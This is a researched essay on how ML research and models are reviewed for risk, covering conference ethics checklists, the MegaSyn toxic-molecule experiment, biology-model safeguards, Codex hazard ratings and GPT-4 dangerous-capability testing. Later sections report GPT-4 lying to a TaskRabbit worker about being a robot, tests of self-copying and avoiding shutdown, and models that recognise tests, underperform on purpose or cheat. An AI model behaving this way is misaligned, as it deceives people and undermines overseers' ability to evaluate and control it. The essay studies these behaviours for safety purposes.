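Researchers rarely know who is using their methods and have no power to stop them. Shevlane suggests this is one reason ethics reviewers concentrated on things that authors could see and fix. One paper presented recordings of brain activity from people who wore a headband while doing mental tasks. The participants had consented, an ethics board had approved the study, and the data were anonymous. The ethics reviewers still asked about data protection and paid little attention to how people might use brain-scanning headbands.

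NAACL's organisers defended this emphasis. They argued that nobody can predict the future perfectly, so authors should clearly describe what they know, such as the energy they used and what they paid their data labellers, and discuss possible applications thoughtfully. A warning can also help a developer who reads it, though nothing obliges developers to read or follow it. When a paper described a way to reconstruct a full medical scan from a faster one, NeurIPS told the authors to add that nobody should use the method on patients without further study.

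Better rules could make authors more candid and give the organisers more choices, but authors would still not know what other people will build or how much one paper adds to the work of thousands of researchers.

### From statements to checklists

NeurIPS dropped the separate statement in 2021, after its organisers concluded that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. Authors instead filled in a checklist on matters such as whether others could reproduce the results, with one question on whether they had discussed possible negative effects on society. The discussion could go anywhere in the paper but now counted towards the page limit, so the organisers allowed an extra page. Ashurst and colleagues point out that authors could use that page for something else, so discussing harm again took up space that they could have used for material such as another experiment.

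*Reflections on the NeurIPS 2023 Ethics Review Process* (Chen, Mackey and Poland, 2023) reports that 396 people served as ethics reviewers that year, nearly four times as many as in 2021.

NeurIPS's 2026 rules require the checklist but not a separate section on broader impact. Reviewers may flag possible violations of the conference's code of ethics, which bars research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. The code also says authors should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards. Ethics reviewers can comment on a paper but cannot reject it. In extreme cases, the programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds even if the science is excellent.

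ICML divides the powers in the same way, but its 2026 rules still require a separate impact statement, which does not count toward the page limit. Authors whose work has only the usual consequences of progress in machine learning may copy two sentences from the rules word for word. These say that the paper aims to advance the field and that it has many potential consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML encourages authors to consider whether they need to say more, since an ethics reviewer will see the statement if someone flags the paper.

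Authors whose work is abstract mathematics can use the standard wording instead of inventing a harm or a benefit. But an author who has not thought about risk can submit the same two sentences as one who thought about it carefully and found nothing unusual. In 2020, one respondent to Abuhamad and Rheault's survey had predicted that the statements would become a formality as authors borrowed from earlier papers, and ICML's rule explicitly allows authors to reuse the same text.

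ICLR has relied more on encouragement. In 2022 it invited authors to include an ethics statement but did not require one, and its code of ethics says it "should not be seen as prescriptive". Language conferences have made it easier for readers to compare authors' checklist answers with what they did. Starting with the EMNLP conference in 2025, accepted papers include their completed checklists as an appendix, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025).

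### Stanford's review before funding

Conferences review research after the work is finished. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021), by Michael Bernstein, Margaret Levi and colleagues, describes a review that researchers at Stanford University designed to take place before a project starts. Applicants for certain grants from Stanford's institute for AI had to submit a short statement of the risks their project posed to society and how they would reduce them. The institute first chose projects on their merits. A panel from several disciplines, including computer science, medicine and philosophy, then read the statements and could ask for changes. The institute released the money only after the review was complete.

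Like the American rules on bird flu research, this process moves review ahead of funding. An applicant who learns of a problem at this stage can still collect different data, consult the people affected or drop part of the plan. The process also covers the wider effects on society that university ethics boards leave out.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. In a survey of the researchers, 58 per cent said the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. These answers are more encouraging than those Abuhamad and Rheault received from NeurIPS authors. However, the Stanford researchers were reporting on their own behaviour to a university that funded them, and the survey had no comparison group. It also does not show whether the altered projects did less harm.

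Review before funding avoids the choice between publishing finished work and discarding it, but it makes the consequences harder to predict, because nobody yet knows what the project will find. It also covers only people who need that funder's money, so a company that pays for its own research can start without it. A panel that considers one project at a time can also miss a risk that builds up across many.

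### Asking how a paper affects existential risk

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed instead that researchers analyse how their work might affect existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects. They supplied a worksheet that researchers could complete for a paper, covering how the work might reduce such a risk, directly or indirectly, and whether it would also make AI systems more capable in general.

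The second part matters because a method that improves safety may also speed up the development of more dangerous systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that safety researchers should look for methods that improve safety relative to general ability. Suppose one method raises a model's score on a test of honesty by 10 points and its score on a test of general ability by 8. Another raises the honesty score by 6 points and leaves the ability score unchanged. By their standard, the second method may be the better contribution, even though it improves honesty less.

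The proposal partly addresses the problem with judging papers separately. An author can say whether a method makes AI systems more capable in general without foreseeing a particular application, and the ICLR authors who deleted their warning about losing control could have included it in the worksheet. But a score on a test of ability cannot be converted into a probability of extinction, and the worksheet sets no limit that a paper must stay within. Authors also judge their own work, and they have the same reasons to play down its dangers as they did when writing impact statements.

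Critics can also object that such risks are too remote for a single paper's author to say anything useful about them. The NeurIPS organiser whom Shevlane interviewed thought that asking authors to speculate several steps ahead about theoretical work would not be particularly helpful. ICML's current *Research Ethics* rules allow for this view by telling authors that they need not fully address risks from general-purpose methods that others might apply in speculative or unforeseeable ways.

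## The drug-discovery model that proposed toxic molecules

Conference rules affect only the researchers who submit papers. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in Raleigh, North Carolina, used machine learning to look for medicines for rare and infectious diseases. It had never considered how someone might misuse its programs until 2020, when it was invited to speak at a conference on chemical and biological weapons.

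### The experiment

The conference, Spiez CONVERGENCE, takes place in Switzerland every two years and covers how new science might create such threats. Its organisers wanted a talk on the misuse of AI in drug discovery. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* describes how the company's chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a senior scientist, Fabio Urbina, prepared for the talk.

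Their program, MegaSyn, proposes and scores molecules. It normally penalises those it predicts to be toxic, which steers the search towards safe drugs. For the talk, the team made the program reward toxicity instead and left it running overnight on a 2015 Mac. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules. Some were known chemical weapons, and many were new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic than an existing nerve agent.

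Urbina said the run was no different from the company's ordinary work. He and Ekins wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line, and decided not to narrow the list or test any of the molecules. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, thought they were right to stop once they had shown a potential threat. Urbina, Ekins and two colleagues published a commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022 that left out the operational details. They also briefed the White House's science office.

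### Why the company had not considered misuse

The team had spent decades using computers to improve health. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) quotes them as writing that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us". They added that drug researchers are not trained to think about misuse, and that doing so is "not even required for machine learning research".

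By 2022 NeurIPS had begun asking authors about harmful effects on society, but a drug company could publish elsewhere without being asked. MegaSyn's developers had thought carefully about toxicity, and the model's penalty for it was meant to protect patients from accidental side effects. But they had overlooked deliberate misuse, much as the makers of ImageNet checked their labels thoroughly and overlooked the people in the photographs.

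The case counts against the idea that researchers ignore risk because other people apply their work, since this company both built and used its program. It fits the institutional explanation better, because people outside the company whose job was to think about weapons raised the question, although they did so through an invitation to speak, which is much weaker than a rule. Weak technology does not explain the delay either, because the team needed no new capability to get its result.

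Urbina and colleagues recommended that scientists discuss misuse at major conferences, that funders and review boards ask for broader impact statements, and that universities teach ethics, especially to computing students. They also suggested a hotline for reporting anyone developing toxic molecules for non-medical purposes. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers warn AI for drug discovery could make biochemical weapons* adds a code of conduct for companies to the list.

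They also suggested that developers could restrict access by offering models through an API, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3, and checking users' credentials first. Ekins suggested limiting how many molecules a user could generate at once. The company promised similar restrictions on its own future models. But GPT-3 was expensive to reproduce, whereas drug-design programs were cheap and already common, so restricting MegaSyn would do little to limit access to the others.

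### From a design to a weapon

The company never made any of the molecules, so nobody knows how many would be as toxic as the program predicted. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who works on biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. She thought regulation could be premature until someone showed that the technology would readily help people develop weapons.

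Von Csefalvay (2022) replied at greater length in *A different shade of grey*. He agreed that the tools were open to misuse, and said nearly everyone in the field already knew that a search for safer molecules could be reversed. But no model can reliably predict whether chemists could make a molecule at reasonable cost, and many drugs that look good on a computer fail in trials. A weapon also needs properties other than toxicity. A state willing to break the law on chemical weapons already has effective agents to choose from, so it has little reason to look for new ones. He feared that alarming headlines would lead to rules that hindered medical research without stopping a determined state.

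His argument is partly about which step is hardest. Suppose an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of finding a suitable molecule and then a 1 per cent chance of making and using it, so the overall chance of success is 0.5 per cent. A perfect design program would raise the first figure to 100 per cent but the overall chance only to 1 per cent. An attacker content with a known agent would gain nothing from the program. Still, doubling a small risk may matter if enough people could die.

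The answer also depends on who the attacker is. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* (2026) distinguishes ordinary people, committed groups with some money and knowledge, and states. Ordinary people would struggle to make a new molecule, and states could build their own datasets and models. The groups in between are harder to judge. One such group was Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Sarin was already well known, so even that attack did not require a new molecule.

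On the other side, Elana Fertig, a computational scientist at Johns Hopkins, thought that generating so many candidates so quickly could speed up the development of weapons. Urbina and colleagues pointed out that many companies make chemicals to order, with few checks on what customers ask for. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026) argues that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect a drug-design program, but did not show that the molecules were toxic. The experiment is therefore good evidence of a hazard but weak evidence of how likely the harm is. The company did not estimate that likelihood, and the sceptics who called it very low gave no figure.

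### Small models outside the large companies

Developers of the largest general-purpose models now routinely test them for biological risks before release. Assessments limited to those developers would not have covered MegaSyn, which a small firm ran on an old computer.

It would also miss most of the specialised models that followed. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (2026) lists 1,196 models released since September 2024, including programs that design proteins, propose drug molecules or predict the properties of viruses. Universities produced most of those whose makers are known. The largest training runs for biology alone used about a hundredth of the computing used to train a leading general model, so laws that apply only above a set amount of training computing would not cover them. Changing the limit would not help much, because progress in these models seems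 to depend more on good data than on computing, according to Epoch AI.

Reviewing every small model would waste effort, since most are harmless. RAND, an American research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain rated 57 leading biological tools for their potential for misuse. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, they rated 13 red, meaning high concern, and 15 amber, meaning that each should be reviewed individually. The other 29, just over half, were in neither group. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that 61.5 per cent of the high-concern tools (8 of 13) were fully open source.

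### The protein designers' commitments

Programs that design new proteins can help make medicines or, if misused, toxins. In October 2023 the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held a meeting on AI safety, which led to voluntary commitments in 2024. UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* reports that more than 100 senior scientists from over 20 countries initially joined. They promised to avoid research "likely to cause overall harm or enable misuse of our technologies".

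In 2024, more than 170 research team leaders, by the count in the Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science*, signed commitments to report worrying research and to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. They included the institute's director, David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize that year. The signatories generally favoured open access to AI tools but, according to The Decoder, accepted restrictions on systems with unresolved risks.

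The promise about DNA addresses the gap between design and manufacture that the sceptics had stressed. A designed protein can do no harm until someone makes it, usually from DNA, so a DNA supplier can stop an order even if nobody assessed the model. But Brackmann, Reiners and colleagues (2026), in *Protein design, generative AI and biological security*, warn that screening by similarity to known toxins may miss a new protein that works in the same way. In one test, proteins redesigned by software got past the screening. According to Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, the screening software could be updated to catch them, and they did not work well enough in the laboratory. DNA screening would not have stopped MegaSyn's molecules, because chemists make such molecules without DNA.

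As at Asilomar, scientists drew up the rules for their own field, and signing was voluntary. Generate:Biomedicines' *Responsible Use of AI* (2026) mentions that several senior members of the protein-design company signed as individuals. Signatories promise to avoid harmful research, but the commitments the institute describes do not let an outsider stop a project. A follow-up meeting in January 2025, the *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*, recommended further steps, and members of the same initiative have called for reviews before and after scientists develop a model.

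### Leaving viral data out of training

Some developers have tried to keep models from learning dangerous abilities by leaving data out of their training. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, learns from DNA sequences much as GPT-2 learned from text. Its developers excluded certain viral sequences from the training data. The developers of its predecessor, Evo 1, and of ESM3-open, a protein model with public weights, did the same. Hanke and colleagues report that these exclusions made the models worse at tasks relevant to misuse while preserving their general performance.

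Leaving out data costs little and needs no continuing supervision, which suits a university laboratory that cannot afford to run a monitored service. But developers have to decide before training, because if they find a problem in the finished model, they may have to train it again. The protection is also weak once the weights are public, because other people can train the model on the missing data. The same data can also help researchers who study viruses in order to treat or prevent disease.

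Restricting access avoids some of these problems. In 2026 NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published a framework in which developers rate a tool's risk, offer different levels of access and check that users are legitimate. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for GPT-Rosalind, a life-science model that the company offers to vetted developers and US government partners. Few specialised models work this way. Only 3.8 per cent of the models in Epoch AI's database are available solely through an API.

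### How many models have an assessment

Epoch AI also counted the models whose developers had reported looking for risks before release. It accepted any formal process, such as a written risk analysis or a consultation with biosecurity experts, and did not require a threshold or anyone with the power to refuse release. Even so, only 2.5 per cent of the 1,196 models had a documented risk assessment, and 2.3 per cent had reported tests for dangerous abilities.

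| | Share of all 1,196 models | Approximate number | Of which leading general language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented risk assessment | 2.5% | 30 | 18 |
| Any documented safeguard | 3.2% | 38 | 21 |

The numbers in the last two columns are calculated from the published percentages. About a dozen of the more than 1,100 other models, or roughly 1 per cent, had risk assessments, including Evo 2. Only 1.4 per cent of the other models had safeguards, compared with 95 per cent of the leading language models.

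An earlier count by Villalobos and Atanasov, in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (2025), similarly found safeguards on fewer than 3 per cent of more than 360 biology models, though the most capable models tended to have more.

These low figures do not show that 99 per cent of developers were careless, because many of the models could hardly hurt anyone and the count does not separate those from the dangerous ones. Developers may also have assessed a model without writing about it. Epoch AI used language models to read most of the papers, and its staff then checked every safeguard the programs reported, which would remove false reports but not find safeguards the programs had missed. The figures also do not measure whether the safeguards work. Still, developers are unlikely to have routinely made careful assessments without reporting them, because Urbina and colleagues had never considered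 misuse and no binding rule required anyone to do so.

### Review before a model exists

Hanke and colleagues propose reviewing risky biology models before anyone builds them. A review would begin if the developers could reasonably expect the model to have a dangerous ability, or if they planned to train it on sensitive data about pathogens. Reviewers would weigh the risks against the benefits and recommend precautions such as leaving out data or restricting access. As a last resort, they could advise against building the model.

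Early review makes more sense here than for a general language model, because the makers of a specialised model usually know what it is for. A team that sets out to predict which mutations help a virus escape the immune system can see the danger before writing any code. Funders could also require a review, as the US government did for bird flu research, and universities already have committees that deal with biological hazards.

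Hanke and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal still depends on the lead scientist to report the project, and that this scientist may fear losing time or money. They also acknowledge that experts may disagree about what a team could "reasonably" expect. They leave numerical limits to future working groups, but suggest that developers commit in advance to specific measures, such as giving the model only to vetted users if tests reveal a particular ability.

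Such a review might well have missed MegaSyn, because the proposal focuses on pathogens that could cause a pandemic and MegaSyn designed small molecules. MegaSyn's intended purpose was also harmless, so a reviewer would have had to think of reversing it. RAND is developing a calculator that developers of biological tools can use to rate their own models. It might prompt them to consider such a reversal, but only if they choose to use it.

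General AI systems are also making specialised tools easier to use. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes agents that can plan a task and use other software to carry it out. Bengio and colleagues report that agents can already operate some biological tools, but that little research shows how much this helps a novice. A laboratory might reasonably judge its program safe to publish because only specialists can run it, but that judgement could become wrong if agents later allow non-specialists to run it too.

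## GPT-4: testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release

Few developers of biology models have reported assessing risks, but OpenAI tried a formal method of risk assessment in 2021 and 2022 on a language model that wrote computer code. Its next large model, GPT-4, went through months of testing before the public could use it.

### The Codex hazard analysis

Codex was a GPT language model that OpenAI had trained further on public code from GitHub. It wrote programs from descriptions in English. The paper that introduced it, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), included a hazard analysis, partly to encourage other large machine learning projects to do the same. Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues explained the method, which they took from safety engineering, in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022).

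Khlaaf and colleagues first had to test what Codex could do. Codex handled programs in which two or three variables depended on each other, but struggled with four or more. It did badly at code that runs several processes at once, and it could not have written an aircraft's software from a list of requirements. The team used these results to judge how likely each harm was.

The team gave each hazard a number for severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), and a letter for likelihood, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The likelihood scale came from a US Department of Defense safety standard. The usual definitions of severity did not cover all the harm a language model might do, so the team added discrimination, incitement to violence, and false information that leads people into harmful mistakes, among others. Each combination of severity and likelihood had a consequence.

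| Rating | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 1A, 1B, 1C, 2A, 2B, 3A | Unacceptable: stop operations and fix the problem at once |
| 1D, 2C, 2D, 3B, 3C | Undesirable: upper management accepts or rejects the risk |
| 1E, 2E, 3D, 3E, 4A, 4B | Acceptable after management has reviewed it |
| 4C, 4D, 4E | Acceptable without review |

Khlaaf and colleagues initially rated two of their three published sample hazards 2B, in the top row. One was that Codex might write biased code, such as a program that assumes everyone is either male or female. The other was that Codex, when given code containing a mistake, might add more mistakes, which could leave the finished software open to attack. The team estimated that controls such as usage rules, blocked outputs and security checks would lower both to 2C, where management could accept them.

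OpenAI had not rated the severity or likelihood of GPT-2's risks, or said in advance what would stop its release. The Codex method did all of this, but its ratings were judgements. Khlaaf and colleagues wrote that numerical estimates were not always possible and that how far each control reduced a risk was still an open question. Even so, lowering a rating from B to C changed the response from stopping operations to asking a manager.

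The third sample hazard, someone using Codex to help build a weapon, shows how loose the ratings could be. The team rated it 1E, catastrophic but improbable, then changed the rating to 3E because of limits on how much code a user could request. Such limits would normally reduce a harm's likelihood rather than its severity, but the likelihood was already at the bottom of the scale. Both ratings are in the same row of the table, so the change didn't affect what management had to do.

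### Seven months of testing

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. The system card published with the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the tests OpenAI ran between those dates. More than 50 outside experts took part in red teaming, which means trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. Their fields included chemistry, nuclear risk, computer security, law and healthcare.

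The experts worked with early versions, one of which had few safeguards. That version suggested where to look for unlicensed guns, for example, but the released version refused. OpenAI used such findings to train GPT-4 to refuse dangerous requests and to build software that detects misuse. The safeguards were imperfect, and the released version still wrote a hostile sentence when a tester asked for a statement of hatred towards Jews that Twitter would not remove.

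The red team studied weapons risks by putting the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 sometimes saved several hours of research without any loss of accuracy. But its answers were often too vague to use, and longer answers were more likely to contain errors. The testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances.

One tester connected GPT-4 to software that could search the scientific literature, modify molecules and check whether a supplier sold them. Starting from a leukaemia drug, the combined system found similar chemicals for sale, and the tester ordered one. The supplier required a university or laboratory address, but the package arrived at the tester's home, and OpenAI could not tell why. Urbina and colleagues had warned about weak checks by chemical suppliers a year earlier, after their own program proposed toxic molecules.

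OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of experts affected the results. Most of the experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries and many had advanced degrees, so they probably focused on the risks that universities and AI companies already worried about.

### Could GPT-4 survive on its own?

OpenAI also gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to keep advanced AI under human control. ARC wanted to know whether GPT-4 could, on its own, earn money, copy itself to new computers and avoid being shut down. A program with those abilities might be very hard to stop.

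A language model only produces text, so ARC wrote a simple program that ran the commands GPT-4 generated and returned the results to it. GPT-4 could also write out its reasoning and pass work to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this system, given a cloud computer and a little money, could keep itself running. The tasks included setting up another language model on a new server, tricking a particular person with a fake email, and hiding its traces.

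In one task, GPT-4 needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. When prompted to reason aloud, GPT-4 wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

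The story attracted much attention, but it is weak evidence that GPT-4 could have completed the task alone. ARC's testing team later became a separate organisation called METR. METR's *The TaskRabbit example* explains that people helped the model when it got stuck for seemingly trivial reasons, because the team wanted to explore abilities just beyond its reach. The exchange does show that GPT-4 could produce a plausible lie to get a task done.

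ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at surviving and copying themselves. But it could not train them further for the task, and it never tested the version that OpenAI released. The released version could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems, and weakness in both areas had held the earlier versions back. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a later study by the same team, tested agents using GPT-4 and a rival model, Claude, with much less human help.

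### Whether a result could have stopped the release

OpenAI could have withheld GPT-4, but its system card named no result that would have required it to. The card gave no ratings like those for Codex and described the release as a balance between reducing risk, allowing good uses and learning from experience. OpenAI also wrote in the card that ARC would need to train the final version for the task and test it before anyone could reliably judge these abilities, but it released GPT-4 without waiting for those experiments.

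OpenAI feared that releasing GPT-4 would push rivals to hurry and lower their safety standards, so it recruited forecasters with good track records to predict the effect. They expected that waiting another six months and announcing the model more quietly would slow such a race. OpenAI reported the forecast but did not say that it had changed the release date.

The testing changed what GPT-4 would do for its users. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements, although no law required it to. This is some evidence that companies sometimes assess risk without outside pressure, but it is weaker because the work also improved the product in a way customers wanted. On OpenAI's own tests, the released GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than its predecessor at avoiding false statements about the world.

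### How a dangerous capability evaluation works

ARC's experiment was an early dangerous capability evaluation, a test of whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm. A full evaluation of whether a model can help a person do harm has five steps. A simple example is testing whether a model can help someone write fake emails that trick employees into revealing passwords.

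1. The testers write a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, how, and where AI would help. Here it might be a criminal who writes poor English and wants to get into a company's network.
2. They choose a task that is safe to run and stands in for the dangerous step. Volunteers could write emails to imaginary employees.
3. They try to draw out the model's full ability, which researchers call elicitation. They may remove its refusals, give it tools, train it further or teach the volunteers to use it well.
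4. They score the results by rules fixed beforehand, ideally with graders who do not know which emails the model helped to write.
5. They compare the scores with those of similar people who did the task without the model. The difference is known as uplift.

Without the last step, testers can mistake an existing danger for a new one, because a model may give an alarming answer that anyone could have found with a search engine.

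### OpenAI's study of biological threats

The most detailed early example is OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), which tested a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. In the study, 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course, answered questions about making biological weapons. Within each group, OpenAI randomly assigned people to use either the internet alone or both the internet and GPT-4.

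Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote five tasks, one for each stage from choosing a biological agent to releasing it. Each task concerned a different agent, so that nobody could combine the answers into a plan. Participants worked under supervision for up to five hours. An expert marked the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4, and a second expert checked the marks.

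| | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| People with GPT-4 | 25 | 25 |
| People with the internet only | 25 | 25 |
| Version of GPT-4 | Research version that did not refuse | Standard version |
| Average gain in accuracy | 0.88 points | 0.25 points |
| Average gain in completeness | 0.82 points | 0.41 points |

GPT-4 did not make people faster or make their answers more original. The students may have gained less partly because of the version they used. About 10 per cent of their conversations included a refusal, and some students spent time trying to get round the safeguards.

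None of the differences was statistically significant. By the standard OpenAI used, they were all small enough to put down to chance. That standard was strict because the team made many comparisons. If researchers accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm on every comparison, some will probably look significant by chance. The usual correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of comparisons. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 comparisons, so the threshold for each would be 0.1 per cent.

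A small study will miss many real effects at the 0.1 per cent level. If people's scores on one task typically differ from the average by 2 points, and each group has 25 people, the gap between the two groups' averages will typically vary by about 0.57 points by chance. To pass, the gap would have to be more than three times as large, or nearly 2 points. In that case, GPT-4 could have raised scores by one point and the study would probably not have confirmed it. OpenAI noted that total accuracy would have passed without the correction.

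The correction reduces the risk of false alarms, which is useful when judging whether a new drug works. But in a safety test, missing a real danger may be worse than raising a false alarm. OpenAI made this point too, and read its results as a sign that GPT-4 might help experts somewhat.

Even a larger study would not have settled how much uplift was dangerous, because nobody had agreed on a threshold. OpenAI tried counting the people who scored at least 8 out of 10. On almost every task, more people reached that score with GPT-4 than without it, though again the difference was not statistically significant. But OpenAI had used its judgement to choose 8, and only a 10 was supposed to mean that the answer would work. OpenAI concluded that it did not yet know how much increased access to information would be dangerous.

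The participants also gave only written answers. Even without GPT-4, they found detailed instructions online more easily than OpenAI had expected. Because biological attacks are still rare, OpenAI suspected that laboratory access and practical skill were the greater obstacles. Sceptics had made a similar argument about the toxic molecules that MegaSyn generated.

### Uplift studies in 2026

By 2026 the results had become harder to dismiss. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio and colleagues) describes how several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because earlier tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In 2024 OpenAI had instead looked for proof that GPT-4 gave much help, and had not found it. When studies are small, the outcome can depend on whether a company requires proof that a model helps or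 proof that it does not.

Large studies with people remain uncommon. A 2026 review of open problems in managing the risks of advanced AI, by Ziosi and colleagues, found that companies often do too little research on how much their models add to human abilities, including in high-risk areas such as hacking. Such studies need many qualified participants, take a long time and can create security risks. OpenAI kept its own study small because every participant would learn something about biological threats. A company that releases several models a year can also repeat an automated test on each one far more easily than it can recruit another hundred people.

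### Failure to find a dangerous ability

Testers know that a model can complete a dangerous task once it has done so, but they can't conclude from a failure that it is unable to. Ziosi and colleagues point out that testers may use less computing power, fewer attempts or worse tools than people who use the model later.

The number of attempts alone can make a large difference to the result. Suppose a model completes a task on 2 per cent of attempts. If the attempts are independent, a tester who tries 10 times has an 18 per cent chance of seeing it succeed, while an attacker who tries 200 times has a 98 per cent chance. Extra attempts help an attacker most when success is quick to recognise, as in breaking into a computer. They help less in laboratory work, where someone following bad instructions might need weeks to discover each mistake.

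Testers can reduce the problem by training the model for the task, removing its refusals and leaving a margin between the scores they observe and the level they consider dangerous. OpenAI took some of these steps in 2024 when it gave experts a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse, but the model could not browse the web or use other tools. Even skilled testers may be unable to determine the most a model can do. When METR tested OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024, the model did no better than the best public model METR had already evaluated, but METR could not confidently say how much more o1-preview might be able to do.

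A model's abilities can also improve after a test, when someone builds better software around it. A developer that still controls access can then test again and add safeguards.

### From an ability to a risk

Capability tests measure what a model can do, not how likely it is to cause harm. OpenAI stated in GPT-4's system card that its red team had not tried to estimate how likely anyone was to use the model to develop unconventional weapons. Ziosi and colleagues warn that evaluation results alone cannot measure risk and that developers have little guidance on how to combine them with other evidence.

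Suppose 100 people a year attempt an attack with three steps, and each step succeeds 10 per cent of the time. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, so one attack succeeds every ten years on average. If a model raises the success rate of one step to 50 per cent, the chance becomes 5 in 1,000, and an attack succeeds every two years. If access controls then keep the model from 90 of the 100 people, its capability score stays the same, but the expected number of successes falls to 90 × 0.001 + 10 × 0.005 = 0.14 a year, or about one every seven years.

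Researchers have begun to make such calculations with real evidence. Ziosi and colleagues describe one method in which researchers split an attack into steps, estimate how it would go without AI, and use test results to judge how much AI changes each step. A team has used this method to build nine models of the risk from cyberattacks. Events that have never happened are harder to model, because researchers have to guess how many people would try to cause them and how severe the harm would be.

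If tests show that a model clearly cannot help with any important step of an attack, its developer can call the added risk low without guessing how many attackers there are. OpenAI could make this argument about much of what GPT-4 failed to do. The argument weakens as models improve, so developers of the most capable models have the greatest need for estimates of likelihood, which capability tests don't provide.

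Some developers have since published thresholds that link test results to required safeguards, but someone still has to decide how much risk a given result represents.

### Who chooses the tests

OpenAI chose the outside experts who tested GPT-4, decided which versions ARC could use and published the results itself. Such arrangements are common. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on audits that were called external even though the developer picked and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes block publication of bad results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments rely on public information and products, and that when a developer grants deeper access, it can strongly influence the timing, the scope and what the assessors publish.

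Developers have reasons to limit outsiders' access to their models. An outsider with a copy of the weights could leak them, and detailed results of a weapons test might help an attacker. Developers also know their models best. But an assessor who can only send requests to a finished product may miss dangers that access to the weights or training data would reveal.

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free use of their models. It still needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. Of the 15 evaluation reports listed in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, 12 involved a partnership with the developer. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which publish weights that anyone can download.

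Brundage and colleagues propose audits in which independent experts see confidential records, interview staff and choose their own measures. They define four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest. Auditors at the highest level could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. An auditor at any level could check a developer's claims more reliably than the public can, but could not stop a release without further powers.

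### Models that recognise tests

All these methods assume that a model behaves in a test much as it does in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. A model may identify a test by its artificial setting or a familiar type of question.

A model that recognises a test might hold back and so look less capable than it is. It might also behave more cautiously than it would with real users, and so look safer than it is. Recognising a test does not prove that a model has done either. A model may also look more capable than it is if it gets full marks through a loophole in the test.

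Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers can check it for signs that a model is underperforming on purpose. METR used another AI system to read GPT-5's reasoning before the model's release in August 2025. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the review helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI answered a list of questions about whether the results could be misleading, which made METR more confident in the results.

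This check works only if the model's written reasoning reflects what produces its answer. It also depended partly on what OpenAI told METR, so METR had to trust the company whose model it was testing. METR expected the approach to need considerable further work as models improved.

Testers could instead make their tests more realistic by using working software, live websites and real people, as ARC did when GPT-4 contacted a TaskRabbit worker. Such tests are harder for a model to tell from ordinary use, but a capable model can do real damage in them, and some tests in 2026 caused incidents.

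## Claude Opus 4: thresholds set in advance and written risk reports

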